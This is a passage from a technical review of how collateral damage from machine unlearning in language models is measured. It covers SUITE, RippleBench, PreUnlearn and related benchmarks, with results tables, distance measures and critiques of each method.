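| JensUn++ | 87 | 0 | 32 | 43 | 36 | 70 |

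General knowledge survived every method except gradient difference, but all the unlearned models did badly on tier 0. The original model answered 11 of the 25 tier 0 questions correctly, and four of the six unlearned models answered none correctly. These counts don't distinguish refusals from false answers, though a refusal is less likely to mislead a user. When asked for the year of the shuttle's first flight (1983), the JensUn++ model refused to answer, the NPO model gave 1981, and the PDU model denied that the shuttle had existed.

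The experiment also shows why the retain set and the retain test must be separate. NPO's accuracy rose from 28% to 77% on reworded questions from the retain set, but fell from 36% to 21% on new questions from the same five tiers. If Peleg and colleagues had tested only on the retain set, they would have reported a 49-point gain and missed the 15-point loss.

SUITE has the opposite problem to WMDP++, because the original model does poorly on many of the questions. The model answered only 36% of the syntactic questions correctly, so no method could lose more than 36 points there. An evaluator can measure the side effects more clearly by counting the questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model didn't. The evaluator also needs to count the questions that only the unlearned model answered correctly, because any change to the weights will flip some answers in both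 directions.

### When MMLU misses damage for another reason

Dilution only partly explains why MMLU is insensitive. Peleg and colleagues also removed all four topics one after another from three models, this time with a much fuller retain set. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, in percentages.

| Model | MMLU | General knowledge | Tier 0 | Syntactic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
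| Original | 79.8 | 89 | 40 | 34 | 59 |
| Gradient difference | 79.8 | 78 | 19 | 24 | 53 |
| NPO | 78.6 | 70 | 9 | 12 | 61 |
| PDU | 78.5 | 44 | 13 | 21 | 44 |
| JensUn | 79.7 | 92 | 39 | 34 | 72 |
| JensUn++ | 79.7 | 90 | 37 | 32 | 63 |

No method changed the MMLU score by more than 1.3 points, but PDU halved accuracy on the general-knowledge questions, which are about as far from the four targets as MMLU is. Dilution can't explain this difference, because the damage was not confined to a small area.

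The likely reason is that MMLU only requires the model to choose a letter, while SUITE requires it to write an answer, and PDU had badly damaged the model's writing. A measure of variety in its longer responses fell from 808 to 400, which indicates heavy repetition. Its responses to ordinary requests scored 8% in a comparison with the original model's, where 50% would mean equal quality. A model can evidently still recognise a correct option after losing much of its ability to state the answer. WMDP++ can miss this loss as MMLU did, because its boundary questions are also multiple-choice.

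### Damage that follows wording

The question about Usain Bolt has the same form as "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" but has nothing to do with space flight. Peleg and colleagues give it as an example of the syntactic questions but don't show how any model answered it. In the first experiment, accuracy on these questions as a group fell from 36% to 6% with gradient difference, 20% with PDU, 24% with JensUn and 26% with NPO. These methods seem to have taught the model to withhold or garble its answer partly in response to the form of the question.

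In another example, from *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), removing facts about the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi using questions like "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" can affect the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?" The paper cites earlier work in which performance dropped more on questions with the same form as the forget set than on those with related content.

SUITE's results appear to support this. The original model scored 36% on both the syntactic questions and tiers 1 to 5, and four of the six methods lost more on the syntactic questions. But the retain set in that experiment included questions from tiers 1 to 5 and none chosen for their form, so it protected only the nearby topics. A fair comparison would need a retain set that included both kinds of question or neither.

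RMU barely affected the syntactic questions (34%) but was very sensitive to the word "Challenger". Peleg and colleagues asked the RMU model ten harmless questions containing the word, about topics such as the Dodge Challenger and Challenger Deep, and it produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote "challenger" in lowercase, it gave plausible answers, though many were wrong.

For example, one question was how many metres deeper Challenger Deep is than Mount Everest is tall. With the capital letter, the RMU model mostly repeated the word "in". With the small letter, it answered 11,000 metres. The correct answer is about 2,185, but the original model's answer was 11,034, so the lower-case version shows hardly any damage. Changing the case of one letter doesn't change the question's meaning, so this is strong evidence that the RMU model had learned to react to a token.

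This would also explain why RMU did badly on both removal and retention. Tier 0 questions name the shuttle, and the RMU model answered none of them. Reverse questions about the disaster leave the name out, and the model's answers to those still revealed all 25 facts it was supposed to have lost.

The average for the lexical questions fell only from 70% to 56%, which understates how severe the problem was. These questions cover ten phrases from the topic, and some probably triggered RMU less often than others. Evaluators should therefore report results for each phrase as well as the average.

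Other work has found the same weakness with a different target. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with a term common in WMDP's forget set. In an abstract algebra question, for instance, "2" became "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. Accuracy fell from 61% to 50% with RMU, but changed by less than a point with gradient ascent and NPO. *RA$^2$* (2026) uses the same kind of test, with "SARS-CoV-2" as an answer option for the definition of a keloid, a type of scar.

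Damage to tier 0 is harder to interpret because those questions share both meaning and a name with the target. Evaluators could separate the two effects by calling the shuttle OV-099, its NASA designation, after checking that the original model recognises it. If accuracy recovers, the name caused the damage; otherwise, the model has probably lost knowledge of the shuttle itself.

### Better-annotated training data

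Much of this damage depends on what the retain set contains. Peleg and colleagues repeated the *Challenger* experiment with SUITE's full training data, which adds reverse questions to the forget set. It also expands the retain set with questions from tier 0 and tiers 6 to 10, as well as syntactic, lexical and general-knowledge questions. The original model averaged 51.1% across all the retain-test questions.

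| Method | Retain test, narrow data (%) | Retain test, full data (%) | Facts still recoverable, narrow data (%) | Facts still recoverable, full data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 23.8 | 45.2 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 45.7 | 49.1 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 | 4 | 0 |

With the better data, four of the six methods improved on both removal and retention. The researchers conclude that every method except RMU did so, but NPO removed far more of the target while doing one point worse on the retain test. RMU did three points better on the retain test but still removed nothing. Gradient difference gained 21 points on the retain test, which almost closed the gap it had with JensUn on the narrow data. A comparison of these two methods would therefore reach very different conclusions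 depending on the retain set.

It's less clear which annotations helped. The only experiment that left out one kind of question at a time used JensUn++, which had the least damage to repair. Leaving out the syntactic questions lowered its overall retention by 2 points. Lexical accuracy was 68% without the lexical questions and 62% with them. Some tier 0 questions contain the same words as the target, so they may have had the same effect as the lexical questions.

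In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), the choice of retain set had a much smaller effect. Replacing a retain set of purpose-built neighbours with general Wikipedia text lowered the score on neighbours from 0.584 to 0.564 with gradient difference, and by slightly less with a related method. The direction of the effect agrees with SUITE, but its small size suggests that the benefit of purpose-built neighbours varies a lot with the target and with how poor the alternative retain set is.

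Training on SUITE also makes part of its test easier, because the model has practised on the same kinds of question. Tiers 11 to 15 are the best check on this, since their topics appear only in the test. Removing all four topics from Llama 3.2 3B cut accuracy on these tiers from 57% to 45% with NPO and 47% with gradient difference, but only to 56% with PDU and 55% with JensUn++. NPO and gradient difference therefore still damaged topics outside the training data, while MMLU scores again changed by less than a point.

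### Safe and removed knowledge in the same prompt

All of these tests use separate questions for safe knowledge and the target. A model could pass them by behaving normally until the target comes up, then producing nonsense for the rest of the conversation. Real questions often mix the two. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon.

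BLUR tests this with combined queries, which join a question about the target to an unrelated safe one. After unlearning Harry Potter, for example, the model has to say what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and also name the kingdom of Iorek Byrnison, a character from *His Dark Materials*. The evaluator ignores the first answer and measures how much of the original model's answer to the safe question survives:

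$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of the two answers}}{\text{length of the original model's answer}}$$

The original answer comes from asking the safe question alone. The common subsequence consists of words that appear in both answers in the same order, even if other words come between them.

On the WMDP version, recall for gradient ascent was 0.23 when Hu and colleagues asked the safe question alone and 0.06 when they combined it with a hazardous one. For NPO, it fell from 0.19 to 0.06. Most methods also lost at least half their recall on Harry Potter and on RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. Recall fell less on TOFU, where gradient ascent went only from 0.32 to 0.31.

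The paper does not report the original model's own recall on the combined queries. Answering two questions at once could change or shorten the second answer even without unlearning, as happens in one of the paper's examples. When asked only about Euler's theorem, the original Zephyr-7B started with a prime number $p$ and an integer $a$. When a question about norovirus came first, it started with a number that is the product of several primes. The two answers share few words, so even the original model would have had low recall. A second control could join two safe questions to separate the effect of the target from that of the format.

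Multiple-choice questions make the comparison cleaner. *RA$^2$* puts a hazardous WMDP question before a safe MMLU question and scores only the safe answer, so differences in phrasing don't matter. Diamant and colleagues similarly put several solved examples before each boundary question on biology, taken either from WMDP or from the other boundary questions. They also tested the original model. These are the scores for three methods on Zephyr-7B.

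| Model | No examples (%) | Hazardous examples first (%) | Safe examples first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| RMU | 47 | 26 | 25 |
| SimNPO | 67 | 25 | 25 |
| ELM | 28 | 77 | 93 |

The examples made no difference to the original model, so the format alone can't explain the changes in the others. The models trained with RMU and SimNPO fell to the level of guessing, and safe examples did as much harm as hazardous ones. This suggests that any text close to the target can trigger the damage, which would be a serious problem for a biologist who asks several questions in a row.

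ELM's score instead rose from 28% to 93%. The unlearned model must have kept most of the knowledge, and the test without examples mainly measured its failure to use it. Evaluators should test boundary questions both with and without examples, because either score alone can be badly misleading.

Some questions can't be split into a safe part and a forbidden part. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 such questions comparing Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5, once for leaving out Harry Potter and once for being right about *The Lord of the Rings*. In more than 80% of cases, the rating for *The Lord of the Rings* was below 3.

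It is hard to say how much of that is damage. A model with no knowledge of the Elder Wand could reasonably say so and discuss only the Ring, or decline to compare them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the right response is unclear, so these questions belong in the disputed group. But some failures are clearly damage, such as when the model unlearned with gradient ascent repeated the question and said nothing about the Ring.

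## Measuring how damage falls off with distance

A single retention score can't show where the damage is, because a small drop in performance everywhere and a severe drop near the target can give the same average. A ripple curve, which plots the drop against distance from the target, would be roughly flat in the first case and would fall with distance in the second.

SUITE's tiers, whose order people checked by hand, give a rough version of such a curve. RippleBench builds a curve automatically for any target. Its name comes from RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark that tested whether editing one fact also changed the facts that follow from it. Rinberg and colleagues use "ripple effect" more broadly, for any unintended change to related knowledge.

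### From a score to a curve

The curve starts from $\Delta(c')$, the drop in accuracy on a concept $c'$ between the original and the unlearned model, which Rinberg and colleagues call the knowledge-delta. If the original model gets 80% of the questions about mumps right and the unlearned model gets 65%, the knowledge-delta for mumps is 15 points. The ripple-effect function averages the knowledge-delta over all concepts at the same distance $x$ from the target $c$:

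$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(c') \mid d(c, c') = x\right]$$

The evaluator can choose any nonnegative distance $d$. It doesn't have to be symmetric, so the distance from anthrax to ricin can be smaller than the distance from ricin to anthrax.

Rinberg and colleagues expect a good curve to be high near the target and low far from it, but they don't prescribe a shape in between. A steep fall close to the target suits a developer who wants to preserve neighbouring knowledge, while someone who wants to stop a model from rebuilding the target from related facts might accept a more gradual fall.

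### Choosing a distance

RippleBench measures distance in two ways, both using an embedding model that turns each Wikipedia article into a vector. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two articles' vectors. Retrieval rank orders the other articles by that similarity, with the most similar at rank 1. These are the first seven articles for two of the topics.

| Rank | 2001 anthrax attacks | Agent Orange |
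|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthrax weaponization | Agent Orange (album) |
| 2 | Bruce Edwards Ivins | Citrus Red 2 |
| 3 | *Bacillus anthracis* | Rainbow Herbicides |
| 4 | 2003 ricin letters | 1975 LaGuardia Airport bombing |
| 5 | 1995 France bombings | Orange (word) |
| 6 | 2000 millennium attack plots | Blood orange |
| 7 | 23andMe data leak | Orange (colour) |

Agent Orange was a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam, but the only closely related article on the list is the one on Rainbow Herbicides. The list starts with an album of the same name and also includes a food dye and a fruit. Unlearning could remove all of a model's information about the herbicide and leave its information about the album intact, and the curve would then show almost no damage right next to the target.

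Another problem with rank is that it depends on how many articles Wikipedia has on a subject. Rinberg and colleagues note that the article at rank 400 for influenza may still be closely related, while the list for the Hadza people of Tanzania may drift off topic by rank 50. For the anthrax attacks, an article on a leak of genetic data appears at rank 7. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the number of articles. But it can't independently check rank, because both are calculated from the same vectors and contain the same mistakes, such as the album.

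A third option is to count the links between two concepts in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as connections such as "anthrax – is caused by – *Bacillus anthracis*". This would place the herbicide far from the fruit, but link counts can be misleading too. Two researchers whose names often appear together may have no link in the graph, and two very different bacteria may be only two steps apart because both link to "bacterium". The graph may also contain errors. Peleg and colleagues criticise *The Unlearning Mirage* (2025), a benchmark that relies on a graph built by a language model, because facts that the model should forget can end up among those it should retain.

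None of the three distances accounts for wording. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* treats questions of the same form as a separate kind of neighbour, alongside entities directly connected to the target and entities that are only similar to it. A question about Donald Trump's birth is far from one about a Renaissance historian's by any measure of meaning, even if both have the same form, so damage to it would appear as distant on a ripple curve or not appear at all.

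### Building RippleBench

Rinberg and colleagues built their main dataset from the biology questions in WMDP.

1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reads each of the 1,273 questions and names the topic it tests. For example, a question about how anthrax toxin is produced becomes *Bacillus anthracis*. This step yields 584 seed topics.
2. A search tool called WikiRAG finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each seed topic.
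3. Claude extracts 5 to 10 facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions based on them.
4. The evaluator puts the questions to the original and unlearned models and averages the knowledge-deltas at each distance.

This produces 352,961 different questions, with roughly 2,600 to 2,750 at each of 999 ranks. That is enough to measure average accuracy at one rank to within about a percentage point, although five questions on the same article provide less information than five on different articles.

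The correct answer is option C for 44.1% of the questions and B for 37.6%, but A for only 10.2% and D for 8.1%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the knowledge-delta because both models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change the model's preference for particular letters. A model with no knowledge left would score 44% if it always picked C but 8% if it always picked D. Shuffling the options before the test would remove the problem.

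### Eight methods on Llama 3

The experiments use unlearned versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct that another team had released. Besides gradient difference, RMU and ELM, the methods tested are RMU with adversarial training, representation noising, representation rerouting (RR), TAR and PB&J. RR maps activations for the target knowledge to unrelated ones, TAR trains the model to resist later attempts to restore that knowledge, and PB&J removes the target's directions from the activations.

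All eight methods lowered accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth for ELM. Gradient difference and TAR caused large losses at every distance, whereas RR and PB&J left accuracy on distant topics close to the original. Earlier tests with MMLU had found only minimal losses for the same eight methods.

The original model's accuracy varies slightly with distance, and the other curves have bumps in the same places. These bumps come from the questions, so an evaluator should plot the change in accuracy from the original model instead of raw accuracy.

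The curves also changed during training. Each method has eight checkpoints, copies of the model saved during unlearning. RMU's accuracy fell steadily across these checkpoints, while accuracy under ELM and gradient difference dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. The choice of checkpoint can therefore change which method looks less harmful.

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the curve is a property of the unlearning method and depends little on the base model. They repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B, and found nearly identical curves. But they tested only ELM on all four models. They tested RMU on Llama and Zephyr, and the other six methods only on Llama.

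In the WMDP++ experiments, RMU lowered the MMLU score much more on Llama-3-8B than on Zephyr-7B, though different settings might explain the gap. A ripple curve measured on one model is a reasonable first guess at another model's curve, but it doesn't replace measuring the second model.

### The gap next to the target

Accuracy on the original WMDP questions was much lower than on RippleBench questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings without removing the underlying concepts. If so, a low WMDP score greatly overstates how much knowledge the methods remove.

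Some of the gap may come from the questions. Specialists wrote the WMDP questions to test hazardous knowledge, while RippleBench's questions test facts from Wikipedia. A Wikipedia article on anthrax also covers harmless topics such as history and diagnosis, and a model should still answer questions on those correctly after successful unlearning. The uneven spread of correct answers across the options could also contribute, because a model that is only guessing can score well above 25% if it picks B or C more often. In cases like Agent Orange, the nearest article isn't about the unlearning target.

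Rinberg and colleagues rule out a fault in the benchmark because question quality didn't vary with distance in their human study. But that study compared RippleBench questions only with one another, not with WMDP questions. A better test would be to reword each WMDP question in several ways, without changing the fact being tested, and check whether accuracy recovers.

### What the human study checked

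The study collected about 5,250 responses from 61 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Half of the material came from the biology dataset and half from a parallel dataset on 100 familiar topics, such as photosynthesis and the Second World War.

| Task | Biology | Familiar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the topic closer to the seed | 61.7% | 43.1% |
| Answer a question with the facts shown | 75.8% | 71.0% |
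| Answer a question without the facts | 47.6% | 46.3% |
| Match an article to its topic | 85.2% | 90.1% |
| Match a question to its topic | 95.8% | 84.6% |

Workers scored low at picking the closer topic partly because they could also answer "equally related" or "I don't know". When one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, they chose correctly 85% to 97% of the time. When both were far away, their accuracy fell to about chance. These results support comparing broad bands of distance, such as ranks 1 to 10 with ranks 250 to 500, but not giving much weight to the difference between ranks 300 and 320.

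Showing workers the extracted facts raised their accuracy by about 25 points, so the questions do depend on those facts. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong when workers could see the facts, possibly because some workers were careless or some questions were faulty. Because the workers weren't specialists, the biology half included only questions that a language model had rated as easy. The study therefore provides little evidence about the harder questions, where errors would be most difficult to spot.

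### Overlap between what should go and what should stay

Peleg and colleagues object that RippleBench shows accuracy changing with distance but "leaves forget/retain overlap unclear". For example, the first neighbour of the 2001 anthrax attacks is anthrax weaponization. A developer who removes knowledge of biological weapons presumably wants the model to forget that topic too, yet RippleBench treats it like any other neighbour. The curve therefore combines intended removal with damage, and this problem is worst at short distances, where the losses are largest.

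An evaluator can fix this by sorting the nearest topics into those that must be removed, those that must be kept and those in dispute, then plotting a curve for each group. People would need to sort only the nearest few dozen topics, since almost everything further away should be kept.

RippleBench also has a less obvious kind of overlap. Each unlearned model has lost all of the hazardous biology at once, but the benchmark measures distance from one seed topic at a time, so the same article can be close to one seed and far from another. On average, each question appears at nearly eight different ranks.

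This can flatten the curve. Suppose a model loses 40 points on every topic within ten ranks of any seed and nothing elsewhere. If a fifth of the articles at rank 600 from one seed are within ten ranks of another, the curve will show an 8-point loss at rank 600, where there should be none. Some of the losses that Rinberg and colleagues report on distant topics could arise this way. Placing each article only at its smallest distance from any seed, an alternative they mention, would avoid most of the problem.

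### Perplexity at three distances

*PreUnlearn* (June 2026) uses only three distances but varies the target much more widely. It groups passages from Wikipedia into 10 subject clusters and draws 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each, for 100 in all. For each forget set, the researchers unlearn a fresh copy of the model and test it on three layers of text:

- the forget set itself
- other passages from the same cluster
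- passages from the other nine clusters.

The measure of damage is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Dividing the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before gives 1 if nothing has changed. The calculation needs no questions or answers, so it takes little enough compute to run on 100 models and every cluster.

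With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the average ratio was 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on the same cluster and 2.42 on other clusters. The order was the same on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and for two other methods, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens. The amount of damage varied widely. On the forget set, gradient ascent reached a ratio of 12.85 on Qwen, while NPO and UNDIAL stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 on both models.

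### The collateral damage ratio

A method that barely changes the model will do little damage anywhere, so *PreUnlearn* divides the damage by the effect on the target:

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\ln(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

Here $f$ is the forget set and $e$ is text the model should retain. Since the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, $\rho$ compares the increase in loss on $e$ with the increase on $f$. It is 0 if the loss on $e$ does not change, 1 if both losses rise equally, and more than 1 if the loss on $e$ rises more.

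The researchers also tested one set of models, Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with gradient ascent, on a multiple-choice quiz based on the same passages. This gives two ways to calculate the ratio, from perplexity and from the drop in quiz accuracy.

| Text | Perplexity ratio | Quiz accuracy before and after | Drop in points | Damage ratio by perplexity | Damage ratio by quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% → 52.1% | 9.3 | 1 | 1 |
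| Same cluster | 3.49 | 57.9% → 54.3% | 3.6 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Other clusters | 2.31 | 59.0% → 56.2% | 2.9 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

For the same cluster, the damage to related text, as a fraction of the damage to the target, was $\ln 3.49 / \ln 4.97 = 1.25/1.60 \approx 0.78$ by perplexity but only $3.6/9.3 \approx 0.39$ by quiz accuracy. Both figures use averages over many models, so they only approximate the paper's ratio for individual pairs of texts.

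The likely reason is that perplexity counts every token, while the quiz tests only facts. Most tokens in a sentence carry no fact. In separate experiments, *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that tokens expressing the relevant knowledge made up less than 10% of a model's answers about famous people. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of all the words in the forget set, including common ones like "the" and "was". Those words also appear in nearly all other text, so this part of the damage spreads a long way.

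Perplexity therefore shows how widely unlearning has disturbed the model's language, but it is a poor measure of how much knowledge the model has lost, including knowledge of the target. *PreUnlearn* describes the perplexity ratio as a measure of how much the model forgets, yet the model still answered 52.1% of the quiz questions about the forget set correctly after the ratio had risen to about 5. If each question had four options, the model had kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

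The quiz may understate the harm to someone who asks an open question, because a model can recognise a correct option after losing much of its ability to write the answer, as happened with PDU in SUITE. The quiz also gives only weak evidence that performance fell more on related text than on distant text. The drops differ by only 0.7 points, and even with 1,000 questions per layer, a score near 57% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Evaluators should report both measures where they can, and add written answers for at least a sample of the questions.

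The ratio also becomes unstable when a method has little effect on the target. If perplexity on the forget set rises by 5%, a 2% rise elsewhere gives a damage ratio of 0.41 and a 3% rise gives 0.61, so a difference of one percentage point increases the ratio by about half. This matters for NPO and UNDIAL because some of their effects were this small.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

Unlearning a large model many times to find a safe forget set takes a lot of compute. *PreUnlearn* therefore tries to predict the damage ratio from the texts alone, using 80 features of the forget set, the other text and the relationship between them. The researchers trained three standard kinds of regression model: ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees.

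They used nine of the ten clusters for cross-validation, leaving out one at a time, and kept the tenth for a final test. The table shows how much of the variation in the damage ratio the predictions explained ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). The third column uses whichever regression did best in cross-validation, and the last uses whichever did best on the tenth cluster.

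| Model and method | Cross-validation | Tenth cluster, regression chosen beforehand | Tenth cluster, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The third column is the fairer measure, because a developer can't know which regression will work best on a new subject. In that column, the predictions explained 82% to 87% of the variation for UNDIAL but only 50% to 57% for the other two methods. The test covers only one new cluster, and another might give quite different results.

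Features that compare the forget set with the other text predicted damage better than features of either text alone. The strongest was the distance between their average embeddings, with less damage at greater distances. On Llama, adding the other features to the average embeddings raised the rank correlation between predicted and real damage from 0.43 to 0.54 for gradient ascent and from 0.35 to 0.56 for NPO, but made no difference for UNDIAL. The paper doesn't explain why it elsewhere reports much higher rank correlations for the full predictor, including 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, against 0.59 in this comparison.

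The savings are also smaller than they look, because the regression must first be fitted to measured damage. That took 90 unlearning runs for each combination of model and method. It would be worthwhile for a company that regularly handles removal requests with one model and one method, but not for a developer who needs to remove a single topic.

### Why nearby knowledge suffers more

Embedding distance works as a predictor because it partly reflects how the model itself stores knowledge. As Zhao and colleagues' analysis of linear regression showed, a change aimed at the forget set carries over to other examples in proportion to their overlap with it. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work out what gradient ascent then does to the loss. Let $x_f$ be the features of a forgotten example and $x_q$ those of an example that should stay. Because the loss is the square of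 the error, the expected extra loss compared with a retrained model is approximately

$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c$ depends on the forgotten example and on the number and size of the steps, but not on $x_q$. If all the vectors have length 1, an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one suffers nine times as much extra loss as an example with a similarity of 0.3.

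Dolgova and Stich also analyse a method that gives the forget set random labels while continuing to train on the retain set. In their simplified setting, enough of this training makes the model's predictions match a retrained model's on every retained example, but they can still be wrong on new examples that overlap with the forget set. SUITE found the same pattern in a language model, which improved on questions from the retain set after unlearning with NPO but got worse on new questions about the same topics.

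Their experiments with image classifiers show that damage can be concentrated in the class the deleted pictures came from. They removed half of the training pictures of couches from a model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and compared the result with retraining. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on all test pictures but by 18.6 on couches. For influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted pictures, the drops were 0.6 and 17.6 points. Random labelling didn't follow this pattern on the test pictures, where accuracy fell by 4.2 points overall but didn't fall on couches. The test set has only 100 couches, so differences of a few points in couch accuracy are weak evidence.

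The paper also includes a forecast that takes much less compute than *PreUnlearn*'s. The evaluator sorts the retained examples by similarity to the forget set, applies a single step of gradient ascent to a copy of the model, and checks which groups lose accuracy. Dolgova and Stich use this only to choose how many of the closest retained examples to train a small helper model on. Their unlearning method then uses the helper model's predictions, instead of random labels, as the labels for the forget set. It is an open question whether one step predicts the damage from a full run on a language model, but the forecast would take only minutes to try.

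Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. After unlearning, the models' answers to retained questions changed more when the questions' internal representations were closer to those of the forget set. They then trained more often on the closest retained questions. On Llama3-8B, this raised the score on neighbouring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, and hardly affected the removal of the target knowledge. The original model scored 87.6, so most of the damage remained.

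They measured closeness with Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the forget set varies in each direction. They preferred it to cosine and Euclidean distance because it best separated the forget set from the retain set. A ripple curve needs the distance that best predicts damage, so separation isn't quite the right test.

Similarity between representations may also be only a rough substitute for similarity between gradients, which are the directions in which each example pushes the weights. A small step of gradient ascent on one example changes the loss on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed some of the personal details that a model had learned, many of them from the emails of the energy company Enron, and measured how far the forgetting spread to other personal details. The spread had a correlation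 of 0.73 with gradient similarity and 0.36 with representation similarity. Its correlation with who had emailed whom was −0.04, so distance in a graph of those email contacts would not have helped predict the spread.

The spread was welcome in that experiment because the other details were private too. The same mechanism should also damage harmless knowledge, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that. Gradients also require access to the model's weights and a separate calculation for every example, so embeddings remain the practical choice for hundreds of thousands of questions.

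Apart from the extra training on close neighbours, all of this evidence is correlational. Topics close to the target might also be harder or rarer in the training data, and be damaged for that reason. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the cause more directly by changing the model and keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia and set aside a few units in every layer of each model for biology. For a share of training that ranged from none to all of it across the models, they let biology articles change only those units. The larger the share, the further apart biology and other subjects were in the model's representations.

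They then removed biology from all six models with three methods. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the most entangled model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the least entangled ones at the same level of forgetting. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, it lost 1.3 times as much, and the difference was within the margin of error. The models lost more on articles about medicine, chemistry and earth science, which weren't used during unlearning, than on other non-biology articles. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more about the models than their entanglement.

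The result also limits what Rinberg and colleagues can conclude from their four base models. These had similar ripple curves, but presumably none had been trained to keep biology separate from other knowledge. The same unlearning method could produce a much lower curve in a model trained that way.

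## Searching for damage that fixed tests miss

Nobody can write a test question for everything a model should keep, and damage can appear where few people would look. For example, removing Pikachu made one model worse at drawing bananas. Random sampling only partly solves this. If unlearning has ruined the answer to one harmless question in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of missing the damage.

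An adaptive search uses past results to choose the next test case, which is how *ProbeLLM* (2026) defines adaptive probing. If a question about frying onions produces gibberish, the search tries more questions about cooking. This can find rare failures quickly, but the questions it collects are not a fair sample, so the results are easy to misread.

### Four conditions for a knowledge hole

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, applied adaptive search to unlearned language models. They count a question as a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

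1. The question is valid and well formed.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set doesn't contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition excludes intended removal from the count, but it can also hide damage. The forget set for hazardous biology comes from research papers, which contain a lot of harmless text. If one of these papers explains what COVID-19 is, a simple question about COVID-19 can't count as a hole, even though most users would expect the model to answer it.

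### Building the questions

A language model creates the "adjacent" questions by picking out keywords from each text in the forget set and writing a harmless question about each keyword. For example, a text about pipe bombs might lead to a question about how plumbers use pipes. This step does not use the unlearned model.

The "latent" questions come from the adaptive search. Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model based on Llama 2 7B to turn seed questions into ones that the unlearned model answers badly. The seeds include the adjacent questions and others based on the retain set, which help the question-writing model cover more topics.

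1. The writer receives a seed and produces a new question $q$.
2. The unlearned model gives an answer $r$.
3. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, reads both and sets the reward.
4. The training algorithm makes the writer more likely to produce questions like those that earned high rewards.

The reward from the judge is

$$J(q,r)=V(q)\,\big[10\,G(r)+(1-G(r))\,c(q,r)\big]$$

$V$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one, and $G$ is 1 if the answer is gibberish and 0 otherwise. For answers that aren't gibberish, $c$ runs from 0 to 9, with higher values for worse answers. A valid question that produces gibberish therefore gets 10, and an invalid question gets 0. The judge prompt in the paper's appendix uses the opposite scale, so anyone repeating the experiment needs to reverse its scores.

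With this reward alone, the writer could keep repeating one successful question. The full objective also rewards variety:

$$R=\mathbb{E}\big[J+\lambda_{\text{ng}}N_{\text{ng}}+\lambda_{\text{s}}N_{\text{s}}\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda_{\text{en}}H(\pi)$$

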